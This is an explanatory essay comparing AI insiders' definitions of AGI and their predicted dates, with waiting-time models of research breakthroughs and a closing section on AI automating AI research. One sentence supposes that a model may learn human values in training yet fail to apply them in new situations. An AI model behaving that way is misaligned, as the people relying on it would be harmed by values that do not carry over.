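Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised the definitions of AGI. She said that what counts as economically valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by, though strictly her argument implies that nobody can say whether it has.

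Altman had made a similar complaint shortly before the launch, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He still thought AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", but said that declaring it would have no significance because OpenAI's staff think of a continuous climb toward superintelligence. Walsh answered that the term matters to a company that is raising money. Siegler, who writes the technology site Spyglass, also called it a marketing term, and complained that his computer still couldn't arrange to get his mother home from the airport.

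Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, agreed with Brockman, writing that "AGI has arrived". His agreement is weak evidence about Astra in particular, since Kantrowitz had mentioned in the April interview that Huang already believed AGI had been achieved.

OpenAI's older definition of AGI, about most economically valuable work, is the easiest to compare with evidence. If Karpathy is right about how little of the economy's work people could do from home, no AI without a body can meet that definition. If Mowshowitz's much higher estimate is right, one could, but it would still have to do the work well. Epoch AI ran a small trial that tested models on actual work, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model Brockman was presenting, was among those that fell short. A month after Astra's release, Hassabis, who sets a higher standard for AGI, still put it two to three years away.

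## What do these people disagree about?

Insiders' predicted dates for AGI range from September 2026 to 2045. The table gives each speaker's main statement about what remains to be done, and any later change to their predicted date.

| Speaker | Date | What remains | Named as missing | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | April 2026 | Even odds: incremental work only, or one or two big ideas | Continual learning, long-term reasoning, memory, consistency | About 2030; in October 2026, 2028–2029 |
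| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | A new principle of learning | Reliable generalisation, continual learning | 2030–2045 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade of work | Intelligence, use of images and computers, continual learning | About 2035 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | Probably no large breakthrough | Perhaps skill at tasks that are hard to check | Even odds of 2027–2029 |
| Sam Altman | Early 2026 | "A lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" | Nothing specific | None given |
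| Greg Brockman | April–May 2026 | The last 20–30% | Connections to the outside world | Within about two years; in September 2026, already here |

### Where each of them puts the finish line

Hassabis told an audience at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026 that his definition of AGI had never changed. IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026) quotes it as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities that humans can". He chose this standard because the human brain is the only general intelligence known to be possible. "And I mean all," he said in an interview covered by heise online's *The next Einstein could be an AI*, where he also warned against using AGI as a marketing term. He wants AI to produce groundbreaking conjectures like Einstein's, or art like Picasso's or Mozart's. No single person can do all of that, so his standard is the best of humanity in every field.

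He proposes the Einstein test as a check. In the version he gave in April, in Y Combinator's *Agents, AGI & The Next Big Scientific Breakthrough*, developers would train a system only on knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it came up with what Einstein published in 1905. That work includes special relativity, E = mc², an explanation of the photoelectric effect using particles of light, and a theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid.

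In February Hassabis had described a different version, with a cutoff of 1911 and general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, as the target. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so the system would have more to build on but a harder theory to reach. In February he called this a true test of a full AGI, but in April he said only that a system that passed would be on the verge of inventing something truly new.

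Either version would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1901 than is used to pretrain a current model, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training data. A few pages of later physics left in that data by mistake could also reveal the answer. Researchers have begun similar tests of whether language models trained only on historical knowledge can retrace major discoveries, as Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens* describes.

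Sutskever thinks the term AGI has misled people. He told Patel that it arose as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else. Pretraining then reinforced the idea of a machine that can do everything, because more pretraining made models better at almost everything. But by that standard "a human being is not an AGI", so he aims for a system that can learn any job. His range of 5 to 20 years also allows time for that system to become superhuman.

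Karpathy originally estimated that it would take ten years to build agents good enough to hire as an employee or intern. The title of Patel's *AGI is still a decade away* applies that figure to AGI. Karpathy's definition of AGI is stricter and includes physical work. He has since applied the ten-year figure to AGI too, so his estimate covers two milestones that could be years apart.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This definition was too vague for a contract with Microsoft under which Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the companies' attempts to fix this. According to a report he cites, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to earn its early investors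 their maximum profit, about $100 billion in total. A very popular product could earn that much without being general. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they agreed that their payments would not depend on OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause.

Two imaginary systems show how much these definitions differ. The first can do every existing office job when it is released but never learns anything afterwards. It might meet OpenAI's definition immediately, if office work makes up most of the economy's value, but it would never meet Sutskever's. Hassabis would also reject it, because it can't learn as people can. The second system starts out knowing as little as a school leaver but can master any profession within a year. It would meet Sutskever's definition on its first day, but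 would meet OpenAI's only after it had learned. Hassabis would accept it only if it could also become a scientist of Einstein's calibre.

### How much the definitions explain

The argument over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI is almost entirely about definitions. In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages, and its post *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* puts Astra at the first. Forrester concedes that what Astra learns "dies with the run", so Astra would not be AGI by Sutskever's definition, even if he and Forrester agreed on everything it can and cannot do. When Jensen Huang claimed that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence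 and no definitions".

Differing definitions of AGI explain much less of the spread in dates. If they were the main cause, people with higher standards would give later dates. Amodei has one of the highest standards, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, yet his dates are among the earliest. Sutskever would start with a system something like a bright 15-year-old, yet his range has the latest end date.

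Hassabis's date has also moved, though his definition has stayed the same. In February 2026 he expected AGI in "five to eight years", or between 2031 and 2034, according to IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026). By October he expected it in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala notes that Amodei gave the same figure of two to three years in January 2025, but for AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, which is not how Hassabis defines AGI.

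### What counts as a breakthrough

Insiders also count breakthroughs differently, even when looking at the same events. Training models to reason with RL, which OpenAI introduced with o1, is a good example because everyone agrees that it mattered.

These people disagree about whether reasoning models were a breakthrough. Altman called them the next paradigm, which implies that they were. Amodei considers RL, which is used to train them, a continuation of scaling, so by his account they required no breakthrough. Karpathy, asked about the big shifts he had lived through, described AlexNet, the work on game-playing agents that followed DeepMind's Atari program in 2013 (which he called "a misstep"), and large language models. He didn't mention reasoning models, although o1 was by then a year old.

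Hassabis's company did much of that work on games, and he takes almost the opposite view. He told Y Combinator that today's reasoning models are in many ways the ideas behind AlphaGo "coming back". On this view, the breakthrough happened in 2016 and o1 applied it to language. He expects many of the next few years' advances to come from the same ideas, including a return of Monte Carlo tree search. If he is right, a major advance could arrive without adding to his count of new ideas.

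Sutskever seems to count reasoning both as a new idea and as a type of scaling. He listed o1's reasoning with AlexNet, the transformer and ResNet (a 2015 design that made much deeper networks trainable) as ideas that researchers could prove without the largest computers. About 15 minutes earlier in the same interview, he had described the move from pretraining to RL as a change from one type of scaling to another.

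Suppose that in 2027 a laboratory solves continual learning by adapting the replay method that DeepMind used for Atari games. Hassabis could call this one of his one or two missing ideas, or an old idea at a larger scale. Altman could call it a medium-sized breakthrough, Amodei could call it engineering, and all three could say they had been right. "One or two" big breakthroughs and "a lot" of medium-sized ones may therefore describe the same work. But different ways of counting can't explain why Sutskever's range extends to 2045, because they don't change how long the work takes.

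### One cause or several

Sutskever traces most of the faults he sees in models to poor generalisation. He suggests that it also explains part of the difficulty of making AI safe, since a model may learn human values in training and then fail to apply them properly in a new situation. Hassabis and Karpathy instead list separate faults.

If the faults share a cause, fixing it should improve everything at once, and work on individual faults should give disappointing results. If they are separate, they should disappear at different times, as they have so far. Coding agents became reliable enough for Karpathy in December 2025, and Astra learned unfamiliar games efficiently by September 2026, but no model yet learns a job the way a new employee does. This favours the people who list separate faults. Sutskever could answer that developers removed each fault by having models practise that kind of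 task, without fixing the cause they share.

A recent test of consistency shows how hard this is to settle. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of simple everyday questions that a model must answer correctly every time. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) reports that the best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 models answered every repetition and variation correctly. The standard is strict, because even a model that rarely makes mistakes is likely to make one over many answers.

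Hassabis can take the result as evidence that consistency is still missing. Karpathy would see it as too few nines of reliability. Sutskever could say that a model that fails when someone rewords an easy question never properly understood it. The type of error would help decide between them, since mistakes on exact repetitions of a question suggest unreliability, while mistakes that appear only when the wording changes suggest poor generalisation.

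Karpathy is closer to Sutskever here than his list suggests. He told Patel that models rely too much on what they have memorised and do badly on tasks that go beyond what exists on the internet. He wants researchers to find a way to remove some of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core", the part of a model that solves problems. This is a proposal for improving generalisation, and he described it as a matter for research.

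### Discovery or labour

Developers can close a gap that needs labour by putting enough money and effort into known methods, but they may not be able to close one that needs a discovery, however much they spend.

The strongest claim that a discovery is necessary comes from inside Google DeepMind. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Someone who knows that rain wets the street and sees rain can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who has often seen wet streets after rain can infer the general rule by induction. Someone who sees a wet street and guesses that it has rained is using abduction, which produces an explanation that may be wrong, since a street cleaner may have passed.

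Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for the kind of abduction that produces a new theory. His case study is general relativity. Einstein had too little data to find the theory by induction, and he couldn't have deduced its starting assumptions, because deduction only works from assumptions someone already has. Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly do the deductive work if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He thinks that to reach those assumptions by itself, it would need a world model that simulates physics consistently.

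This is a good account of what Einstein had to do, but it is weaker as proof that language models can't do it. To play the games in ARC-AGI-3, Astra had to guess each game's rules from a few observations and then test them, which is abduction on a small scale. Zahavy could reply that working out what a button does is very different from rethinking space and time.

Deduction alone has gone further than Hassabis expected. In April he thought AI might be a couple of years from solving something like the Riemann hypothesis, and it took less than seven months. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that the first formal version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Hassabis ranks posing problems of that depth above solving them, and he believed that one or two things AI needs to pose them might be missing. He also allowed that it was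 possible that nothing was missing and that a sufficiently creative person could already get such results from existing systems.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives some support to those who expect labour to be enough. In March 2025, Todd predicted that four things would keep driving progress until 2028: pretraining, RL, more computing time per answer, and the software that turns models into agents. By October 2026, all four were still working, and models had improved faster than he expected. However, two of the four had become important only with o1, six months before his prediction, so a similar list made in early 2024 might have left them out.

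Outsiders also can't easily tell from test scores whether closing a gap takes a new idea or just a great deal of practice. Astra's sudden success on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from either.

### The gap that three of them name

Hassabis, Sutskever and Karpathy all say that models lack continual learning, though they disagree about almost everything else in the table. Hassabis came to this view from neuroscience, Sutskever from the theory of learning, and Karpathy from daily work with coding agents. Their views are not fully independent, however, since they work in the same small field and follow one another's interviews.

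The insiders disagree about how much continual learning AGI needs. Karpathy complained that with current models "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it", a problem that good notes might largely fix. Hassabis wants a technique that changes the model itself over time. Sutskever wants a system that can learn a whole profession on the job.

A calculation that Patel put to Karpathy shows why using notes is so much easier than updating a model's weights. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights can hold only about 0.07 bits per training token. In use, the model stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context window, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy therefore calls the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" and, like Hassabis, compares the context window to working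 memory. A model can consult yesterday's instructions almost perfectly if they are in the window. To store them in the weights, a developer would have to compress them enormously without losing what matters or damaging what the model has already learned.

Amodei is the main dissenter. He agrees that models do not learn on the job as people do, but he thinks a long enough context window may make up for it.

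### The same claims with one finish line

To compare the forecasts directly, suppose AGI means an AI that a company could hire for any job done at a computer, and that would learn as much about the job in six months as a capable new employee. This definition leaves out robots, as does the working definition used by a World Economic Forum council on AGI, which covers only "digital settings". The definition here also leaves out the Einstein test, because few employees could pass it.

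By this definition, Brockman could hardly say that AGI has arrived, since his company's newest model fell short in Epoch AI's trial of real office tasks. He and Altman would instead be predicting that connecting models to more software and data, along with many moderate improvements, will soon be enough. Amodei would be predicting that training on a wider range of tasks, with longer context windows, will probably produce such an employee within a few years. Hassabis would give even odds that known methods can do it, or perhaps better odds, since this definition doesn't require an Einstein. Karpathy would expect steady work on many faults to succeed, though his ten-year estimate dates from before coding agents worked well for him. Sutskever would say that no amount of work on current methods will produce an employee who learns like a person.

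People no longer have to settle whether AGI arrived in September, whether o1 was a breakthrough, or how many medium-sized advances equal a big one. They may still disagree about whether AI can invent a theory like relativity, but the answer no longer affects the date.

Amodei and Sutskever have the sharpest remaining dispute, over whether skills that models practise on automatically graded tasks will carry over to work that can't be graded that way. Amodei and Hassabis disagree about whether a model can learn a job by reading about it in its context window or its weights have to change. Karpathy disagrees with Amodei and Brockman mostly about how fast progress will be, because all three expect most of the remaining progress to come from known methods.

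Even people who agree on the answers may give different dates. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He thinks it is "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work. His diagnosis is close to Sutskever's, but he expects superintelligence by 2030, the earliest year in Sutskever's range.

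## How does a number of breakthroughs turn into a date?

Patel and Sutskever largely agree about what models lack, but their estimates of when it will arrive may differ by many years. Counting the missing breakthroughs can't settle a disagreement like theirs, because the date also depends on how often breakthroughs happen. Hassabis, Karpathy and Sutskever did not show how they got from what is missing to a date. The simplest way to get from a number of breakthroughs to a date is a standard model of waiting times, used here only as an illustration.

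### Breakthroughs at a steady rate

Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random but at a steady average rate. The chance of one in the next month is then always the same, however long ago the last one came. The wait for k breakthroughs follows what statisticians call a gamma distribution. If λ is the average number per year, the probability that at least k arrive within t years is:

1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

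Each term in the brackets, multiplied by e^(−λt), is the probability of a specific number of breakthroughs, from zero to k − 1. Subtracting these probabilities from 1 gives the probability of k or more. If breakthroughs come at an average rate of one every three years, the chance of none in five years is 19% and the chance of exactly one is 31%, which leaves 50% for two or more. The median wait for two is therefore about five years.

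The rate of one breakthrough every three years is an optimistic, rounded guess from a short record. The four breakthroughs from AlexNet to o1 came about four years apart on average, and four in the 14 years since AlexNet is one every three and a half years. A rate of one every three years is equivalent to a 28% chance of at least one in any given year.

| Breakthroughs needed | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
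|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 2.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 1.6 years | 5.0 years | 11.7 years |
| 4 | 5.2 years | 11.0 years | 20.0 years |
| 5 | 7.3 years | 14.0 years | 24.0 years |
| 7 | 11.7 years | 20.0 years | 31.6 years |

Doubling the rate halves every wait in the table, and slowing it to one breakthrough every four years makes each wait a third longer. Even when the rate and the count are known, luck makes a large difference. Two breakthroughs could plausibly take 18 months or 11 years.

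Under this model, if three years pass without a breakthrough, the remaining wait is as long as it was at the start. Someone who says AGI is "five years away" in 2026 and again in 2029 may therefore be consistent, though nobody could tell from the forecasts alone.

### From the insiders' dates back to a count

The calculation can also convert a median wait into a number of breakthroughs. At one breakthrough every three years, a wait of 5 years corresponds to two breakthroughs, 10 years to about four and 20 years to seven.

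In December 2025 Hassabis expected AGI to need one or two big breakthroughs and to arrive in 5 to 10 years, but a wait that long corresponds to two to four breakthroughs. The median wait for two would be ten years only if breakthroughs came once every six years on average. He may have assumed a slower rate, or allowed time to turn the ideas into a working system. His October 2026 estimate of two to three years corresponds to about one breakthrough.

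Karpathy's decade corresponds to about four breakthroughs. But he remembers only two or three seismic shifts in about 15 years, or roughly one every six years, which would mean about two in a decade. He might not accept either number, because he expected most progress to come from small improvements.

Sutskever's 5 to 20 years corresponds to two to seven breakthroughs if each end is a median. If he instead meant that he was 80% sure of the range, four breakthroughs fit almost exactly, as the table shows. Yet he talks about one missing principle, and the wait for a single random discovery is much harder to predict. If there were a 10% chance of making it within 5 years, it would take about 109 years to reach a 90% chance. His narrower range makes more sense if much of the time goes to fairly predictable work, such as testing and scaling ideas he already has.

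These comparisons are loose because the three men set different standards for the goal, and none of them said whether the ends of his range were medians or limits. They also didn't give a rate of breakthroughs, and a different rate would change every count.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All figures are median waits in years.

| Assumption | One breakthrough | Two | Five |
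|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate of one every three years | 2.1 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Each breakthrough has a one in three chance of exposing another gap | 3.1 | 7.6 | 21.0 |
| A separate team searches for each | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Each idea takes 18 months to scale up before the next search begins | 3.6 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| The rate doubles every five years | 1.8 | 3.8 | 7.8 |

The table still assumes a known number of missing breakthroughs, and Hassabis doesn't claim to know it. In April 2026 he gave a 50% chance that none were missing, and otherwise expected one or two. If one and two are equally likely, the model gives a 78% chance that every necessary breakthrough will have arrived by April 2030. That agrees with the date he was giving for AGI at the time, but the model assumes no wait at all when no breakthrough is missing, even though a lot of ordinary engineering may remain.

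New gaps can also appear as old ones close. Hassabis added continual learning to his list as his complaint about reasoning narrowed. Karpathy told Patel that something similar happened after AlexNet, when researchers felt they could check off the visual cortex and began to ask about the other parts of the brain.

A breakthrough can also be important without closing any gap on the list. Reasoning models changed the field, but they did not give models a way to learn on the job. If only half of all breakthroughs help close a gap on the list, all the estimated waits double.

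Searching for several ideas at once helps most when many are needed, but only if each search has its own researchers. Splitting the same staff among five problems doesn't produce more discoveries in total. Some ideas also depend on earlier ones. Karpathy's web agent at OpenAI failed because nobody yet had a language model to build it on, and more teams working on agents would not have changed that.

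### How long an idea takes to matter

Past delays between an idea and its first major product ranged from none to more than two years. If developers can look for the next idea while they scale up the last one, only the final delay adds to the total wait, and an 18-month delay would raise the median wait for five breakthroughs from 14 years to 15.5. If each idea has to work at full scale before anyone can find the next, all the delays add up, as in the table.

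Scott Alexander expects future delays between a new method and its large-scale use to be short. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he writes that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up. That work is now done, he argues, so a laboratory that believed in a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. He also thinks laboratories have little reason to risk a new approach while the current one keeps improving. If progress stopped, he would expect a few months of confusion while they tried proposals they already had. In that case, breakthroughs would arrive when developers needed them rather than at random.

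His argument is convincing about computing power but less so about recognition. In 2020 a group at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. The rule put too much into model size, and DeepMind did not publish the correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, until 2022. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs. A laboratory with a promising idea may face the same problem, because small experiments may not show how good the idea is and large ones are expensive to repeat.

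### More researchers and more computing power

If the rate of breakthroughs rises over time, the wait for many breakthroughs shortens more than the wait for a few. If the rate doubled every five years, the median wait for one breakthrough would fall by only about three months, but the median wait for seven would fall from 20 years to less than 10. Whether research is speeding up therefore matters most for the forecasts of people who think a great deal is missing.

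Big breakthroughs have not clearly been coming faster so far. The gaps between the four were about four years and eight months, two years and eleven months, and four years and four months, even though computing power grew enormously over the same period. One explanation is that ideas get harder to find as fast as the effort to find them grows. Alexander thinks these two effects usually cancel out and keep the time between advances roughly constant, but he expects AI to advance faster than that because its research workforce has grown so quickly.

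Three gaps are far too few to check this. Li, Gao and colleagues work out how many would be enough in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026). In their model, each idea improves AI, and better AI finds the next idea sooner. If each idea raised the rate of discovery by 30%, their formula implies that an observer would need to see about eight gaps to distinguish this acceleration from a steady rate with a 5% chance of error. If each idea raised it by 10%, the observer would need about 15. Both figures assume that the observer already knows the starting rate and the size of the speed-up to look for.

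Their model also shows how sensitive dates are to this kind of feedback. Suppose the first wait averages three years and each breakthrough raises the rate by 30%. Five breakthroughs then take 9.5 years on average instead of 15. The waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many breakthroughs would take only 13 years on average. Nobody expects infinite progress, so the model must break down before that point. Li and colleagues find that a fixed delay before each improvement takes effect prevents this runaway, although growth can still become extremely fast. They stress that their numbers are not forecasts of AI development.

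They also point out that whoever builds the model chooses what counts as one idea. If a big breakthrough consists of three medium-sized ones that each arrive at random, the chance of completing it is no longer the same every month, because someone who has already found two of the three is closer to the end, even if outsiders have seen nothing.

### When nobody knows the rate

Alexander gets his own dates from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. He applies it to the time since the last big advance. By his count, transformers and language models arrived nine years ago and modern deep learning arrived 16 years ago. The median wait is then nine years for another advance as large as transformers and language models, or 16 years for one as large as deep learning.

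Under the usual form of the law, a gap that has lasted a years has an a/(a + t) chance of lasting at least t more. Nine years after the transformer, the chance of another advance as large is 25% within three years, but it takes 81 years to reach 90%. After a 16-year gap, the chance of a new advance reaches 25% in about five years. The range is so wide because the law treats a long gap as evidence that the rate of advances is low, whereas the gamma model assumes the rate is known.

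The weak point of Alexander's method is the choice of starting date. His list also includes the reasoning methods of 2024, and a missing idea of that size would have a median wait of only two years. The method therefore requires a judgement about how big the missing breakthrough is, which the insiders dispute. Alexander concludes only that believing AGI needs a new paradigm is not, on its own, a reason to think it is far away, and that claim holds up better.

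### Counting insights since 1945

The Median Group built a timeline model that assumes AI advances by accumulating insights. According to a review by Epoch AI, the group listed past discoveries at least as important as the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard in language work before the transformer. It fitted a straight line to the number found since 1945 and assumed that discoveries would continue at that rate. Users could enter their own estimate of how much of the work was done, or use a distribution that allows the total needed to be many times the number found so far.

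The model's probability of AGI was 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, and its median date was later than the year 3000. Hassabis's date is about a thousand years earlier, mostly because he thinks he knows roughly how many ideas are left. Almost any reasonable rate of breakthroughs gives a date within a few decades if "one or two" are left, but no useful date if the number could be in the hundreds.

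Epoch AI mainly criticizes the model for extrapolating discoveries in a straight line. This is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. Eight Epoch staff members divided their trust among five models and gave this one an average of 3%, with two of the eight giving it nothing.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy forecasts AGI without counting insights. Davidson asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much work and computing power went into the field and that nobody has built AGI. In the basic version, as Epoch AI explains, each year is a trial with an unknown chance of success. Under a rule from the mathematician Laplace, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2). After 70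 failed years, the chance of success in the next year would be about 1.4%. Davidson used a more general rule, partly because Laplace's implies that AI research had a 50% chance of success in its first year.

The answer depends a lot on what counts as a trial. If each increase in computing power is a trial, rather than each year, the recent boom contains many trials in a short time. Reviewers summarise the results very differently. Epoch AI reports the model's probability of AGI as 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, whereas *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts its central estimates around the middle of the century, or as early as the 2030s with growth in computing power included. The method is also designed to ignore what AI can already do. That was reasonable for a starting point in 2021, but it is a serious weakness now that models prove famous conjectures.

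### How much progress came from a few ideas

The insight count treats all discoveries above a certain size as equal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how unequal they are. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

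They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. This is a reason to doubt that many small improvements will multiply neatly, as in "everything plus 20%".

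The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from about 8-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 budgets gives a gain of about 350-fold for the transformer. Chinchilla scaling contributes a factor of 3.7 and everything else about 2.6, for a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the total.

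This helps explain how Amodei can see a smooth curve where others see a few sudden jumps. An idea from 2017 kept yielding larger gains for years because developers kept spending more on computing power, so anyone who compared each new model with an LSTM would have seen steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest. Two big ideas in 11 years is about one every five and a half years. At that rate, the median wait is about four years for one more and nine years for two.

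The study has limits. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. It also stops in 2023 and measures only how efficiently models learn to predict text. It therefore misses reasoning models, and a count of two is too low for anyone who considers them a breakthrough. Byrnes adds that it leaves out the techniques that made long context windows practical, as well as most of the effect of better data, which he considers important. For example, he roughly splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into a factor of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the software to the machines.

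Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* questions one of the smaller entries. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of the network work on each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a constant twofold gain from this design, but Forethought cites two other studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that grow with scale. Mixture-of-experts may therefore be a third big idea that had looked minor.

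Forethought also argues that if good ideas show their advantage only at scale, more computing power makes them easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM on 2026 hardware. This is a reason to expect the rate of breakthroughs to rise with computing budgets, and to fall if the budgets stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on energy or chips could slow progress in algorithms too.

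### Forecasts that leave room for a new paradigm

The most detailed recent forecasts extrapolate what models can do and handle new paradigms mainly by judgement. For example, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, starts from METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that models can complete. It then estimates how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, developers would need before AI could do all of an AI company's programming. Later stages add AI's ability to choose good experiments and its effect on its own development. The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

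Kokotajlo wondered whether new paradigms should be modeled as a percentage chance per year of changing the slope of METR's trend. His proposal has the same structure as the waiting-time model, except that a breakthrough would speed up progress without completing it. The data may already contain one such change. The trend became steeper in 2024, and Kokotajlo thinks a likely reason is that companies began to scale RL. He expected growth to slow again once RL took up most of the training budget.

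The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Kokotajlo's preferred version assumes that each doubling of task length comes faster than the last. Assuming a constant doubling time instead moved his date for fully automated programming five years later, to 2034, but using the faster doubling seen since 2024 brought it back to 2030. His colleague Eli Lifland manually moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for model errors and data shortages.

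The main criticism of this approach, which the builders acknowledge, is that their choices can matter more than the evidence. Their new model put fully automated programming three to five years later than their April 2025 model did, mostly because they changed how they modeled AI's contribution to research. Three months after the new model came out, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

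Much like Hassabis and Sutskever, Kokotajlo considers continual learning and learning from less data the two most plausible gaps in current methods. He would not be surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he doubts that AI needs either ability to automate most AI research. He argues that scaled-up versions of current systems might do that first, and that the missing paradigm shifts would follow soon afterwards. If he is right, the past rate of breakthroughs by human researchers is a poor guide to how long the remaining ones will take.

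## Could AI systems make the remaining breakthroughs themselves?

If Kokotajlo is right that AI may automate most AI research before anyone finds the missing ideas, the number of missing ideas may hardly matter. At an average of one breakthrough every three years, the median wait for five is 14 years. If AI made breakthroughs arrive ten times as often, the median wait for five would fall to about 17 months, which is shorter than the wait for one at the original rate.

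Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to propose, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI. Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to work on it. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which models design and build their own successors with little human help.

How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If AI did half of the work instantly, the other half would still take as long as before, so research would go only twice as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over at least nine tenths of the work.

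### Which parts of research AI does now

Researchers propose an idea, run experiments to test it, judge the results, and add what works to a large training run. Of these steps, AI has advanced furthest in running the experiments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since the count began in January 2025, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown substantially. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems after attendance fell.

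OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how long the agents ran. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of research output, but an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.

OpenAI also says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months still required someone to step in at least once. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

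People still propose most of the ideas and decide whether to scale a system up. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents write, and the company's staff set the priorities and choose which ideas and results to pursue.

### A test of research taste

A researcher has to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them before scaling up an idea. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models do this on eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always the same one, writes the code and runs it on a single GPU. Each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time.

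Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford to do the same job under the same limits. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

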